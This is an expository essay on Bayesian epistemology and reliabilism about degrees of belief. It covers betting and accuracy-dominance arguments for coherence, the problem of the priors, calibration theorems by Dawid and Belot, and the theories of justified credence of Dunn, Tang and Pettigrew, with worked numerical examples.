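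The argument is more convincing if it isn't about money. Buying a bet on not-p for 60 cents has the same results as selling a bet on p for 40 cents: Cleo gains 40 cents if the train is on time and loses 60 cents if it is late. She therefore values a bet on p at both 60 cents and 40 cents. That is a kind of inconsistency even if she never gambles. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting argument, both understood incoherence this way.

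A similar argument supports conditionalization. Alvin Plantinga, a critic of Bayesianism, gives an example in *Bayesian Coherentism and Warrant*. A football fan has a credence of 0.5 that the Detroit Lions will reach the Super Bowl, and of 0.5 that they will win it if they get there. But under his rule for changing his mind, his credence in a win will drop to 1/6 if they get there. A bookmaker who knows this can offer him three bets, each of which he will think fair at the time.

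| Bet | Lions don't reach the final | They reach it and win | They reach it and lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a win, cancelled if they miss the final | $0 | +$30 | −$30 |
| On reaching the final | −$10 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Against a win, offered once they are there | not offered | −$50 | +$10 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

David Lewis showed that a bookmaker can sell bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who updates her beliefs by a rule other than conditionalization. He can't do this to someone who revises her beliefs without a rule, because he can't plan the later bets. This is a gap in the argument, since having no rule hardly seems more rational than having a bad one.

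### Avoidable inaccuracy

Many Bayesians now prefer an argument about accuracy, which doesn't depend on what Cleo would pay for anything. If the train is late, her Brier scores are (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for p and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 for not-p, which add up to 0.52. If the train is on time, the scores swap and the total is the same.

| Credences in p and not-p | Total score if p is true | Total score if p is false |
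|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than Cleo's whatever happens, so they *dominate* hers. She can work this out without knowing anything about the train. No other credences dominate 0.5 and 0.5. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, are much more accurate if the train is late but much less accurate if it isn't.

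A graph helps explain why this happens. One axis shows the credence in p and the other shows the credence in not-p. The truth is at (1, 0) if p is true and at (0, 1) if p is false, and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between these two points. Cleo's credences, (0.6, 0.6), lie off this line. If she moves to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), she gets closer to both ends.

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version of this result, which de Finetti had established for the Brier score. Take any finite list of propositions, score each credence by a rule that is continuous and *proper*, and add up the scores. Then:

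- for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total score in every possible case;
- for a coherent set of credences, no different set scores at least as well in every possible case.

A scoring rule is proper if people always expect to score best by reporting their actual credence. The Brier score is the squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a Brier score of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The plain distance from the truth is improper, because she would expect 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65.

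The argument depends on this assumption. By plain distance, Cleo's total inaccuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever happens, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also total 1. No pair of credences dominates another in her case, because each pair's totals for the two outcomes add up to 2. So a Bayesian must explain why plain distance is the wrong measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes James Joyce's defence, which is that for any coherent credences there is some evidence to which they are the only rational response. If all you know about a coin is that it has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, you should surely be 0.6 confident of heads. But by plain distance, you would expect to be more accurate if you were certain of heads. This is a good reason to reject plain distance, though it relies on a judgement about what evidence supports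 as well as on the value of accuracy.

The theorem also needs some smaller assumptions. The opinions compared must be about the same propositions, since Cleo could otherwise halve her best total by having no opinion about not-p, and her credences must not affect whether the train is late. But the total need not be a simple sum of separate scores, as Pruss (2021) showed in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) addresses the problem of extending the result to infinitely many propositions.

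Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a more interesting difficulty. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and you have credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. By the Brier score, every pair of credences that dominates yours changes your credence in heads, even though it matches the known chance. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 dominate yours, but the obvious correction, 0.7 and 0.3, does not, because it scores worse if the coin lands tails. A Bayesian can reply that your evidence also fixes the chance of tails at 0.3, so your original credences didn't fit it. That seems right, but it means you need your evidence as well as the dominance argument to work out which coherent credences to adopt. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have argued that the pursuit of accuracy can also justify the rules about evidence, though Meacham doubts this.

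### Coherent people who are badly wrong

The arguments so far make a strong case that incoherence is a defect, but they give us much less reason to think well of any particular coherent person. Beddor describes "irrational Ira", who, before he had any evidence, was certain that the moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. Ira has a credence of 0 in the negations of these claims, so he is perfectly coherent. He also conditionalizes, but like the person who was certain of space invaders, he can never lose these certainties through evidence consistent with them.

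Ira's total Brier score for "the moon is cheese" and its negation is 2, the worst possible. An incoherent person with a credence of 0.6 in each would score 0.52. This is consistent with the accuracy theorem, because an alternative dominates Ira's credences only if it scores better in every possible case, and his would score a perfect 0 if the moon were cheese. Similarly, no set of bets at Ira's prices guarantees him a loss, but he would still bet his house that the moon is cheese and lose it.

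Beddor also imagines that Ira becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green as he sees more green ones. He can do this without breaking any law of probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ira is sure that exactly 50 of the first 100 emeralds he sees will be green, and thinks every order equally likely. Each green emerald then leaves fewer green ones to come, so his confidence falls. Grace, by contrast, begins by treating every underlying rate of green emeralds, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, so each green emerald makes her more confident that the next will be green.

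| Emeralds seen, all green | Grace's credence that the next is green | Ira's credence that the next is green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Both are coherent, conditionalize on the same evidence, and start with a credence of 0.5 that the first emerald is green. Their priors account for the whole difference between them. If all emeralds are green, Ira's expectations get steadily worse as he learns more, but his pattern of reasoning would be sensible for someone drawing cards from a pack that she knew to be half red.

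### The problem of the priors

If both Bayesian rules permit Ira's opinions, what else does rationality require of a prior? This question is called the problem of the priors. Norman's case raises it too, if he has always been 95% sure of his clairvoyance and expected it to leave no signs, because then only a limit on priors could make him irrational.

Subjective Bayesians think rationality requires nothing beyond coherence. Some of them compare coherence with logical consistency. Nobody expects logic to determine which premises we start from, they argue, so we shouldn't expect probability theory to determine our priors. This position is consistent, but it sets such a low standard for rationality that calling Ira rational is hardly praise.

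They can also point out that shared evidence tends to bring people's credences together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorems show that under certain conditions two coherent people must be certain that their credences will merge as they keep sharing evidence. However, merging might take a very long time, and the conditions are substantial. Ira and an astronomer who is certain that the moon is rock will never agree, because neither can change their credence. The theorems also show only that the two people are certain their credences will merge, not that the credences will in fact merge.

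Objective Bayesians instead add requirements. One is *regularity*, which forbids a credence of 0 in any logically consistent proposition. Ira then can't be certain that the moon is made of cheese. But he can have a credence of 0.99 in it, which Beddor thinks is still plainly irrational. An observation 99 times more likely if the moon is rock than if it is cheese should lower Ira's credence to 0.5. But he can also believe that goblins make cheese look exactly like rock, in which case moon samples won't change his mind.

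Regularity is disputed anyway. Someone who learns e for certain and conditionalizes gives not-e a credence of 0, which regularity forbids. Its defenders can use Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which allows for uncertain evidence. Regularity also seems to forbid spreading one's credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, because a person who does this has a credence of 0 that the bias is exactly 0.5. Yet she doesn't seem unreasonable. Some philosophers reply that her credence should be infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

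The *Principal Principle* connects credences with objective chances. Roughly, supposing an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, your credence that it will happen should be 0.7, unless you have other information about the outcome. Almost everyone follows this principle, and it is very useful in statistics. But it applies only once we suppose what the chance is. It doesn't determine how confident Ira should be that the chance is high or low, so he can follow it and still be 99% sure that green emeralds are about to run out.

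Only the *principle of indifference*, the rule that you should spread your credence evenly over the possibilities when you have no reason to favour one, is strong enough to rule out most eccentric priors. If you know only that a die has six similar faces, the principle gives each face a credence of 1/6. But we can usually divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Suppose you know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If you spread your credence evenly over the lengths, your credence that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres should be 1/3. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and sides shorter than 2 centimetres mean an area of less than 4. If you spread your credence evenly over the areas, your credence in the same proposition should be 3/15, or 1/5.

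The same difficulty affects learning. Suppose we are about to see three emeralds. There are eight possible sequences of green and not-green. If we give each a credence of 1/8, then after two green emeralds the two remaining sequences are equally likely, so our credence that the third is green is still 0.5. However many emeralds we looked at, we would learn nothing about the next one. Suppose we instead give equal credence to each possible number of green emeralds, from zero to three. "All three green" then has a credence of 1/4, and "green, green, not green" has a credence of 1/12, because the three sequences with exactly two green emeralds share a credence of 1/4 equally. After two green emeralds, our credence that the third is green is 3/4.

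Objective Bayesians have replies to these problems. Roger White argues that the conflicting answers about the square come from our own mistake, not from the principle. We must have been wrong to judge both that we had no more reason to believe one length than another and that the same was true of areas. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for priors that don't depend on our choice of units or coordinates. For the square this gives 1/2, which makes sense if ratios are what matter, because going from 1 to 2 centimetres doubles the sides, and so does going from 2 to 4. Using areas gives the same answer, since each step multiplies the area by four. Rudolf Carnap tried to justify learning from experience by appealing to symmetries in language, such as the fact that it shouldn't matter which emerald we name first.

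These replies show that indifference need not lead to contradictions, but they do less to answer Beddor's other worry, that it leads to scepticism. If we have no reason, before any evidence, to think that the past is a guide to the future, we should apparently divide our credence evenly between worlds where it is and worlds where it would mislead us. Then no number of green emeralds will give us reason to expect the next one to be green. An objective Bayesian can prefer a division that lets us learn, but if she prefers it *because* it lets us learn, she is relying on more than ignorance.

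Whether Norman should believe his hunch depends on how he divides the possibilities. If he treats "I am clairvoyant" and "I am not" as equally likely, his credence in the hunch should be about 0.5, and he shouldn't believe it. If he distinguishes ten kinds of clairvoyance and gives each the same credence as having no power, his credence that he is clairvoyant is 10/11, or about 0.909, just above the 0.907 he needs for belief.

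Beddor thinks that even if we found the right list of requirements on priors, we would need to explain why those requirements belong on it, especially if everything in epistemology is supposed to serve accuracy. He would rather judge priors by how reliably they track the facts.

### The forecaster who cannot doubt herself

A Bayesian might hope that coherence at least leads to reliability in the long run. A theorem in the statistician Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) seems at first to support this. The paper considers a forecaster who states a probability of rain each day for the next day and then finds out whether it rained. To test her, we select days by any method, provided we decide whether to include each day before knowing its weather. For example, we might select all the days for which she announced about 30%. We then compare her average forecast for those days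 with the proportion on which it rained.

Dawid proved that if she is coherent and her forecasts are her credences given everything she has learned so far, she must be certain that these two figures will converge if the test goes on forever. This is because she expects each day's error (1 or 0 for the weather, minus her forecast) to be zero on average, whatever has happened before. So she expects the errors to cancel out, much as anyone expects heads and tails to even out over many tosses of a fair coin. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback, a coherent person expects to be calibrated only under further conditions.

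Dawid saw this as a problem for Bayesians. Suppose that each day the forecaster also names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded her figure 80 times. Her credences implied that the probability of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. Anyone else would tell her to raise her figures. But she has already taken the record into account in choosing tomorrow's figure, and she still thinks it has a 50% chance of being too low. If she now corrects it because of her poor record, she abandons the credences she said she would have after such a record, and so is incoherent. Dawid concluded that a sensible forecaster should treat her own credences as provisional, like a statistical model that she would replace if it failed, even though this means breaking the Bayesian rules.

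Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem is about an infinitely long run, so no finite record can contradict what the forecaster is certain of. He also pointed out that she would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible piece of evidence, including theories nobody has thought of yet. No human could do this. So real forecasters who revise their opinions after a bad run may be noticing something they had failed to consider. This is a fair defence of real forecasters, but it doesn't show that the ideal one is reliable.

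In Kadane's own example, someone is coherent even though she is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and no even-numbered ones. Suppose instead that her credence in rain is 0.99 on odd days and 0.01 on even days, so that she never sees an event she thought impossible, and that she treats the days as independent. If it really rains on 30% of both, her average Brier score is 0.49, which is worse than the 0.21 she would get by announcing 0.3 every day. She never improves, because she doesn't think one day's weather is evidence about another's. She remains certain throughout that she will turn out to be perfectly calibrated, so her expected reliability is as high as it can be even though her actual reliability is terrible.

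### Belot's theorem and what "typically" means

Dawid wondered whether some coherent prior might correct itself well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none would. For every method of forecasting, there is a possible sequence of weather in which it snows on exactly those days when the forecaster gives snow a probability below 0.5, so her forecasts are miscalibrated.

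Cases like this are typical in one mathematical sense. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, proved that for any forecaster, the sequences of weather that leave her calibrated are rare in that sense.

The sense comes from topology, and Belot explains it with a game. Two players take turns adding as many days of weather as they like to an endless record. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the second wants to prevent it. The second player can always win by making it snow on her turns whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeping it dry otherwise. Each of those forecasts is wrong by at least 0.5, and she continues until the average error is at least 0.25 either for the days with low forecasts or for the days with high ones. The first player can bring the averages back towards zero, but the second can raise one of them again on her next turn, so they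 never both settle at zero. Mathematicians call a set of sequences *meagre*, and count it as negligible, if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the final sequence out of it.

In Belot's theorem, "typically" means roughly that, however well the forecaster has done so far, the weather could always continue in a way that ruins her record, and that this can happen again and again. It doesn't mean "probably". For example, suppose someone gives every toss of a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads. She is calibrated if the proportion of heads settles at one half, which has a probability of 1. The theorem applies to her as well, so in the topological sense she is typically *not* calibrated, but it would be absurd for her to expect to fail on these grounds.

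Typicality is therefore the wrong notion for estimating how likely a forecaster is to be unreliable. The theorem also covers all forecasters, Bayesian or not, so it gives nobody a reason to switch methods. But it makes the Bayesian's *certainty* that she will succeed look less reasonable. She assigns probability zero to the sequences on which she fails, but this is her own probability, and the question is whether to trust it. Dawid replied to an earlier result of this kind that every Bayesian forecaster whose method a computer could carry out gives probability zero to the sequences that defeat all such forecasters, but this shows only that those Bayesians agree with one another.

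The extent of the problem is still under discussion. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando identifies several classes of problems in which Bayesians typically converge to the truth, even in the topological sense of "typically", but shows that every sufficiently complex class also contains problems in which they typically don't. Bayesians can also avoid being certain that they will converge to the truth by giving up *countable additivity*, which extends the rule for adding probabilities to infinitely many possibilities. Adam Elga and others have proposed such modest credences, but *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that these can lead a person to become certain of something false, which seems worse than overconfidence.

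### Plantinga on coherence and knowledge

Plantinga argues that obeying the Bayesian rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for *warrant*, his term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it.

Plantinga uses mathematics to argue that coherence is unnecessary for knowledge. The probability axioms require a credence of 1 in every necessary truth. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so a coherent person must be certain one way or the other. Plantinga was certain of neither, but he still knew that 2 + 1 = 3 and that he lived in Indiana. One might reply that this incoherence is harmless only because it is unrelated to those beliefs. But Plantinga also believed that arithmetic is incomplete, which is a necessary truth, slightly less firmly than he believed that his knee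 hurt. His credence in it was therefore below 1, which made him incoherent about the incompleteness of arithmetic, and it seems he could know it anyway.

Bayesians can answer that they are describing an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reply that striving for an ideal makes sense even if nobody can reach it, and that theorists can remove idealizations one at a time, as scientists do. This explains why Plantinga's uncertainty about Goldbach's conjecture is forgivable, but it doesn't quite explain why it seems correct. If the conjecture is true, the betting and accuracy arguments both imply that 1 is the only acceptable credence in it, yet holding that credence without a proof would be reckless.

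Plantinga argues that coherence is not sufficient by pointing to two things that the Bayesian rules leave out. One is evidential support. If Feike is a Frisian lifeguard and 99 out of 100 Frisian lifeguards can swim, these facts are clearly evidence that Feike can swim. But a coherent person could have a credence of 0.5 that he can swim and a credence of only 0.1 conditional on these facts. If support depended only on her own credences, the facts would be evidence *against* his being able to swim. The best answer is again to count only reasonable credences, which here would give a conditional credence of 0.99, but that requires a solution to the problem of the priors.

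The Bayesian rules also do not determine what a person's evidence is, so they do not require her beliefs to fit her experience. Plantinga imagines scientists who make someone's beliefs respond to experience at random while keeping them coherent. She would obey every Bayesian rule but know very little. A Bayesian can accept this and add a separate theory of evidence, such as Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows.

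But such a theory could change the verdict on Norman. We have assumed that when his clairvoyance works, he learns only that he has had a hunch. If a reliable power can instead give a person the fact itself as evidence, as eyesight arguably does, Norman's evidence would include the fact that the President is in New York. Conditionalizing on that fact would make him certain of it, however low his credence that he is clairvoyant. He would then satisfy both Bayesian rules and have a reliably formed belief. Anyone who still thinks he is irrational has to explain why his evidence is only the hunch, and coherence does not determine what his evidence is.

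## Measuring the reliability of degrees of belief

People with coherent credences can be badly wrong, so perhaps we could judge credences by their reliability instead of their coherence. Because credences are not true or false, reliabilists cannot count how many of them are true. They need another way to measure the reliability of a process that produces credences.

Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, considers measuring reliability by counting how many of the propositions are true, however strong the credences in them. Suppose we know that it rains in our city on 90% of days, but our credence in rain is 0.51 every day next month. If it then rains every day, all the propositions are true, but our credence of 0.51 was still far too low.

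Another proposal is that credences should match objective chances. In Tang's example, Jack, who tells the truth 60% of the time, makes a series of claims. Unknown to us, each claim has an objective chance of either 0 or 1 of being true. A credence of 0.6 in each claim seems justified, although it matches none of the chances. It does match the proportion of Jack's claims that are true, which suggests comparing credences with frequencies instead.

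### Calibration or closeness to the truth

Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, follows Ramsey in measuring a process by its calibration. His measure has four steps:

1. Collect the propositions to which the process gives a credence, both in fact and in nearby situations where things could easily have gone differently.
2. Sort them into groups, so that all the propositions in a group have the same credence.
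3. For each group, square the difference between the credence and the proportion of the propositions that are true.
4. Average these squares, giving larger groups more weight.

In symbols:

calibration score = Σ (nⱼ / N) × (rⱼ − bⱼ)²

Here bⱼ is the credence for a group, rⱼ is the proportion of true propositions in it, nⱼ is the number of propositions in it, and N is the total number of propositions. A score of 0 is perfect.

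Dunn includes nearby situations because a process can be accurate by luck. He imagines a crazy professor who each day lies to the first student who asks him a question, tells the truth to the second, and keeps alternating. Jane has always happened to be the second, fourth or sixth to ask, so he has never misled her, but asking him is still not a reliable way to learn things.

The main alternative is to average the Brier scores of the credences that a process produces, as Beddor does. A forecaster can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose it rains on half the days in a town. Flora announces a probability of 0.5 every day, while Gus announces 0.9 on every day that it rains and 0.1 on every day that it doesn't. Flora is perfectly calibrated and Gus is slightly miscalibrated, because he should have said 1 and 0, but Gus has the better average Brier score, 0.01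 to Flora's 0.25.

Most people would rather listen to Gus, which seems to favour the Brier score. But Dunn gives an example that counts against it. A birdwatcher has a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay in a tree whenever she glimpses a blue patch, and there is one 95% of the time. When she glimpses a red patch, her credence that there is a cardinal is 0.7, and there is one 70% of the time, because berries are red too. A timid birdwatcher sees the same blue patches but has a credence of only 0.6 that there is a blue jay.

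The average Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a *refinement* score, which is the weighted average of rⱼ × (1 − rⱼ) across the groups. The refinement score is 0 if every group contains only truths or only falsehoods, and 0.25 at worst.

| Credences | Calibration | Refinement | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora: 0.5 in rain every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gus: 0.9 or 0.1 in rain | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
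| Birdwatcher: 0.95 in a blue jay | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Birdwatcher: 0.7 in a cardinal | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Timid birdwatcher: 0.6 in a blue jay | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

If the average Brier score measured reliability, the timid birdwatcher's credences would be more reliable than the other's credences about cardinals, and a reliabilist would have to call them more justified too. Dunn finds this absurd, because no credence would be a better response to a red patch than 0.7, whereas 0.6 is clearly too low for a blue patch. Measuring reliability this way also implies that middling credences can never be as justified as extreme ones. Tang makes the same objection, noting that a middling credence that something is a horse may be exactly right if you see only its silhouette.

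A defender of the Brier score could say that a process only needs the best score among the processes available to the person. Tang doubts that anyone can define "available" satisfactorily. If every physically possible process counts as available, hardly any middling credence will be perfectly justified, because a slightly better process is nearly always possible. If only the processes the person is able to use count, a man who cannot follow a simple argument could be perfectly justified in doubting its conclusion.

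The usual worry about calibration is that it is too easy to achieve, and Goldman rejected a calibration standard in 1986 for this reason. If 70% of the propositions someone has an opinion on are true, she can be perfectly calibrated by having a credence of 0.7 in each. Dunn replies that this match would usually be a coincidence, and would disappear if we included nearby situations.

But his reply doesn't cover every case. If someone has an opinion about the negation of every proposition she considers, exactly half of the propositions must be true, so she will be perfectly calibrated if she gives each one a credence of 0.5. Dunn accepts that this makes her perfectly reliable. He compares her to someone who sees a tiger running towards her and concludes only that either there is a tiger running towards her or there isn't, which is reliable but useless.

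On this view, Gus is more informative than Flora but less reliable. That is a good defence of calibration as a measure of reliability, but it makes it harder to believe that reliability is enough to justify a credence.

### The numbered ball

Tang thinks that calibration is not enough for justification because a calibrated process can ignore evidence. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days could have a credence of 0.2 in rain every day without looking at the latest data. She would be well calibrated, but her credence would be unjustified on a day when she had strong evidence of rain.

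He therefore looks at what each credence rests on. A credence's *ground* is the mental state from which the person forms it, such as an experience or a memory, or more exactly the features of that state that she takes into account. Tang's first proposal is that a credence of x in p is justified if and only if it rests on a ground g for which:

objective probability of p given g ≈ x

He uses "objective probability" to mean how often propositions held with such credences would be true across similar cases, including hypothetical ones. He avoids physical chances because, on some views, these are all 0 or 1 in a deterministic universe, which would mean that no credence in between could be justified there.

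This proposal still allows people to ignore evidence. Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), illustrates the problem with an urn that contains 100 numbered balls, half of them white and half black. You know this, but not the colour of each ball. You draw ball 73 and see that it is white, but you base your credence on the number alone, and so have a credence of 0.5 that it is white. Given only the number, the objective probability is 0.5, so your credence matches its ground. Yet it is clearly unjustified, since you can see that the ball is white.

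Tang had noticed the problem himself. In his example, someone seems to see an elephant and ignores her memory of taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. To solve the problem, he added a second condition, that the person must have no *more inclusive* ground on which the objective probability would differ noticeably from x. Your experience of the number and colour together is a more inclusive ground, and on that ground the probability that the ball is white is close to 1, so your credence of 0.5 is unjustified.

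Pettigrew objects that this condition treats people differently when they know the same things. Suppose someone rolls a fair die. A friend who can see it tells Ann that the number is less than 4, and then that it is greater than 1. He tells Ben that the number is 2 or 3. Ann and Ben each have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, based only on their knowledge that the die is fair. Ben's credence is justified by Tang's standard, because the probability is 0.5 both given that the die is fair and given everything he knows. Ann's is not, because one of her grounds is that the number is less than 4, which makes the probability 1/3. It is hard to see why that ground should matter, since she also knows that the number isn't 1.

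Pettigrew accepted Tang's condition in an earlier blog post with the same title, but in the paper he replaces it with a distinction between doxastic and propositional justification. A credence is doxastically justified if it matches the objective probability given the ground it rests on, and propositionally justified if it matches the objective probability given the most inclusive ground the person has. Your credence about ball 73 is then doxastically but not propositionally justified.

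This result is odd because philosophers usually think that doxastic justification requires propositional justification. It seems better to say that a credence is fully justified only if it rests on the person's most inclusive ground and matches the probability on that ground. Ann and Ben would then both be unjustified, since they ignored what their friend told them and were lucky that it made no difference to the answer.

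### Why a match would be worth having

Pettigrew has a more general objection to Dunn and Tang, which he calls the Connection Problem. We value justified credences more than unjustified ones, but neither theory explains why. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who form any opinion on the matter, and neither theory explains why matching an objective probability is better. Calibration doesn't seem valuable in itself either. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a truth and 0.01 in its negation is less well calibrated than someone with 0.5 in each, but her credences are much better.

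Pettigrew's answer starts from accuracy. He proposes that a credence is doxastically justified if no other credence in the same proposition has a noticeably higher expected accuracy given its ground. The expectation here comes from the objective probabilities, not from the person's own credences. If we measure accuracy with the Brier score, and P is the objective probability of the proposition given the ground, then:

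expected Brier score of credence x = P(1 − P) + (x − P)²

Only the last part depends on x, and it is lowest when x = P. For the cardinal, P is 0.7, so the expected score is 0.21 for a credence of 0.7, 0.22 for 0.6 and 0.25 for 0.9. The same credence is best under any continuous proper scoring rule. Pettigrew therefore requires the same match as Tang's first proposal, but he can explain why it matters.

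The formula also helps with Dunn's birdwatchers. The two parts of the sum correspond to refinement and calibration. A person's ground fixes the refinement part, so the most she can do is reduce the calibration part to zero. The birdwatcher has done this with her red patches, but the timid birdwatcher has not with his blue ones. Comparing their Brier scores was unfair because blue patches are better evidence than red ones. Accuracy still explains what is wrong with the timid birdwatcher's credence, as long as we compare it with other responses to the same patch.

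Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to belief. If a true belief has value R and a false one has value −W, believing p has a higher expected value than suspending judgement when the objective probability of p is above W / (R + W). On this view, our threshold of 0.9 amounts to treating a false belief as nine times as bad as a true one is good.

Pettigrew argues that all three theories agree about which credences are justified. If we identify a process by the proposition, the credence and the ground, it is calibrated exactly when the credence matches the objective probability given that ground. But the theories agree only with his amendments, because Dunn defined reliability but not justification, and Tang's second condition must be dropped.

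Moving from beliefs to credences does not bring reliabilists much closer to agreeing with Bayesians about Norman. If 99% of his hunches are true, a credence of 0.99 matches its ground, but the credence of 0.02 that a Bayesian might recommend does not. Adding the rest of his evidence to the ground makes no difference if his hunches would be just as accurate whenever he had that evidence.

### Justified but incoherent

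Beddor notes that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all allow a person to have fully justified credences while breaking the Bayesian rules. In an invented example, Petra has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain when her barometer falls. When the gulls stay out at sea, she has a credence of 0.7 that it won't rain. Over a long period, the barometer falls on 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. The gulls stay out on 100 days, and 70 of those are dry. Both happen on ten days, and it rains on five of them.

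Both of Petra's habits are perfectly calibrated. But on the ten days with both signs, she has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain, which add up to 1.4. Each credence matches the ground it rests on, so each is doxastically justified by Pettigrew's definition. She is in the same position as the forager with the yellow toadstool under the oak, whose habits each met Ramsey's standard.

The verdict changes if Petra has to use everything she has noticed. On days with both signs it rains half the time, so only credences of 0.5 and 0.5 match her most inclusive ground. The probabilities of p and not-p given a single ground must add up to 1, so credences in them that match the same ground must be at least nearly coherent. Tang's second condition also rules out both of Petra's credences.

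Even someone who takes account of all her evidence can be incoherent in some ways. Suppose a friend tells Petra that a certain enormous number is prime. He is right about 70% of the time when he says such things, and she cannot check for herself. As with Goldbach's conjecture, coherence requires her to be certain one way or the other, yet 0.7 seems the right credence.

Tang's treatment of one-off events supports this verdict. The frequency with which Darwin was born in 1809 can only be 0 or 1, so to judge a pupil's credence in this claim, Tang looks at how often her teacher's other claims about Darwin are true. We can similarly look at how often the friend's claims about other numbers are true. Pettigrew, by contrast, considers one proposition at a time when he argues that the theories agree. If the number is prime, the probability that it is prime is 1 given any ground, so his argument implies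 that someone who was certain of it on a whim would be doxastically justified. The theories do not agree about mathematics, and Tang's approach seems better here.

These examples may count against the theories or against the demand for coherence. Beddor thinks it is "a feature rather than a bug" that a reliabilist can approve of one credence without approving of the whole set. Full coherence is extremely demanding, and we want to be able to say something good about people who fall short of it. This seems right in the prime number example, where Petra could become coherent only by finding a proof or guessing correctly, and a lucky guess would not make her more justified.

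It is too generous in the weather case. Petra has noticed both signs but failed to combine them. Like Cleo in the train case, she would accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. A theory that calls both credences fully justified is mistaken because it lets her ignore evidence, not because it leaves out a requirement of coherence.

Reliabilists about belief face a similar problem. Dunn imagines hearing someone in the hallway say that it is raining while a website says that it isn't. If both sources are reliable, trusting either one would be a reliable way to form a belief, but it can't be right to believe both. Goldman's condition about defeaters was meant to handle such conflicts, and a reliabilist theory of credences needs a similar condition.

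### Better and worse justified credences

Tang suggests that a credence is more justified the closer it is to the objective probability given its ground. If that probability is 0.9, a credence of 0.8 is more justified than one of 0.51. He leaves open how to measure the difference. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, argues that Tang's theory doesn't properly explain degrees of justification. Drawing on William Alston's work, Zhao proposes that a person's own perspective can add to the justification of a credence as well as defeat it.

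Norman's case suggests why a reliabilist might want this. If he has a credence of 0.99 in both his first hunch and his sixth, both credences match the objective probability, so closeness to that probability cannot explain why the sixth seems much better justified after five checked successes. On Zhao's view, we could say that Norman's record of success adds to the justification he already had. But a reliabilist who accepts this has to decide how much a person's perspective can add. The more it can add, the less reason there is to think that Norman's first credence was well justified.

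### Evidence that supports no exact figure

Evidence can also be too vague to support an exact credence. Tang's *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences* (2021) discusses an example from Scott Sturgeon in which you know only that between 80% and 90% of the balls in a box are red. Sturgeon thinks your credence in drawing a red ball should be *imprecise*, covering the range from 0.8 to 0.9 instead of a single number. Tang asks whether a reliabilist could accept imprecise credences, which some philosophers reject.

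Calibration is hard to extend to imprecise credences, which are ranges of numbers. The proportion of true propositions in a group is a single number, so it cannot equal a range. If the proportion only has to fall within the range, then a credence covering everything from 0 to 1 is perfectly calibrated whatever the evidence.

Accuracy is no easier to extend to ranges. If we score a range by whichever end is closer to the truth, a range from 0.5 to 0.61 always does better than a credence of 0.6, scoring about 0.15 instead of 0.16 if the proposition is true and 0.25 instead of 0.36 if it is false. We could add a penalty for wide ranges, but then a range from 0.1 to 0.9 would score 0.01 plus the penalty whether or not the proposition was true, while a credence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Whatever the penalty, one would always score better than the other or they would always tie, so evidence could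 never make the range right in one situation and 0.5 right in another. Tang cites results by Miriam Schoenfield that show other ways of measuring accuracy have much the same problem.

Tang's solution is to treat the credence as *indeterminate*, so that there is no fact about which number between 0.8 and 0.9 is your credence. He argues that the objective probability can be indeterminate in the same way. Your ground is that 80% to 90% of the balls are red, which leaves open whether the relevant cases are ones with 80%, 85% or 90% red balls. The probability of drawing a red ball given your ground is therefore indeterminate over the same range, so it matches your credence.

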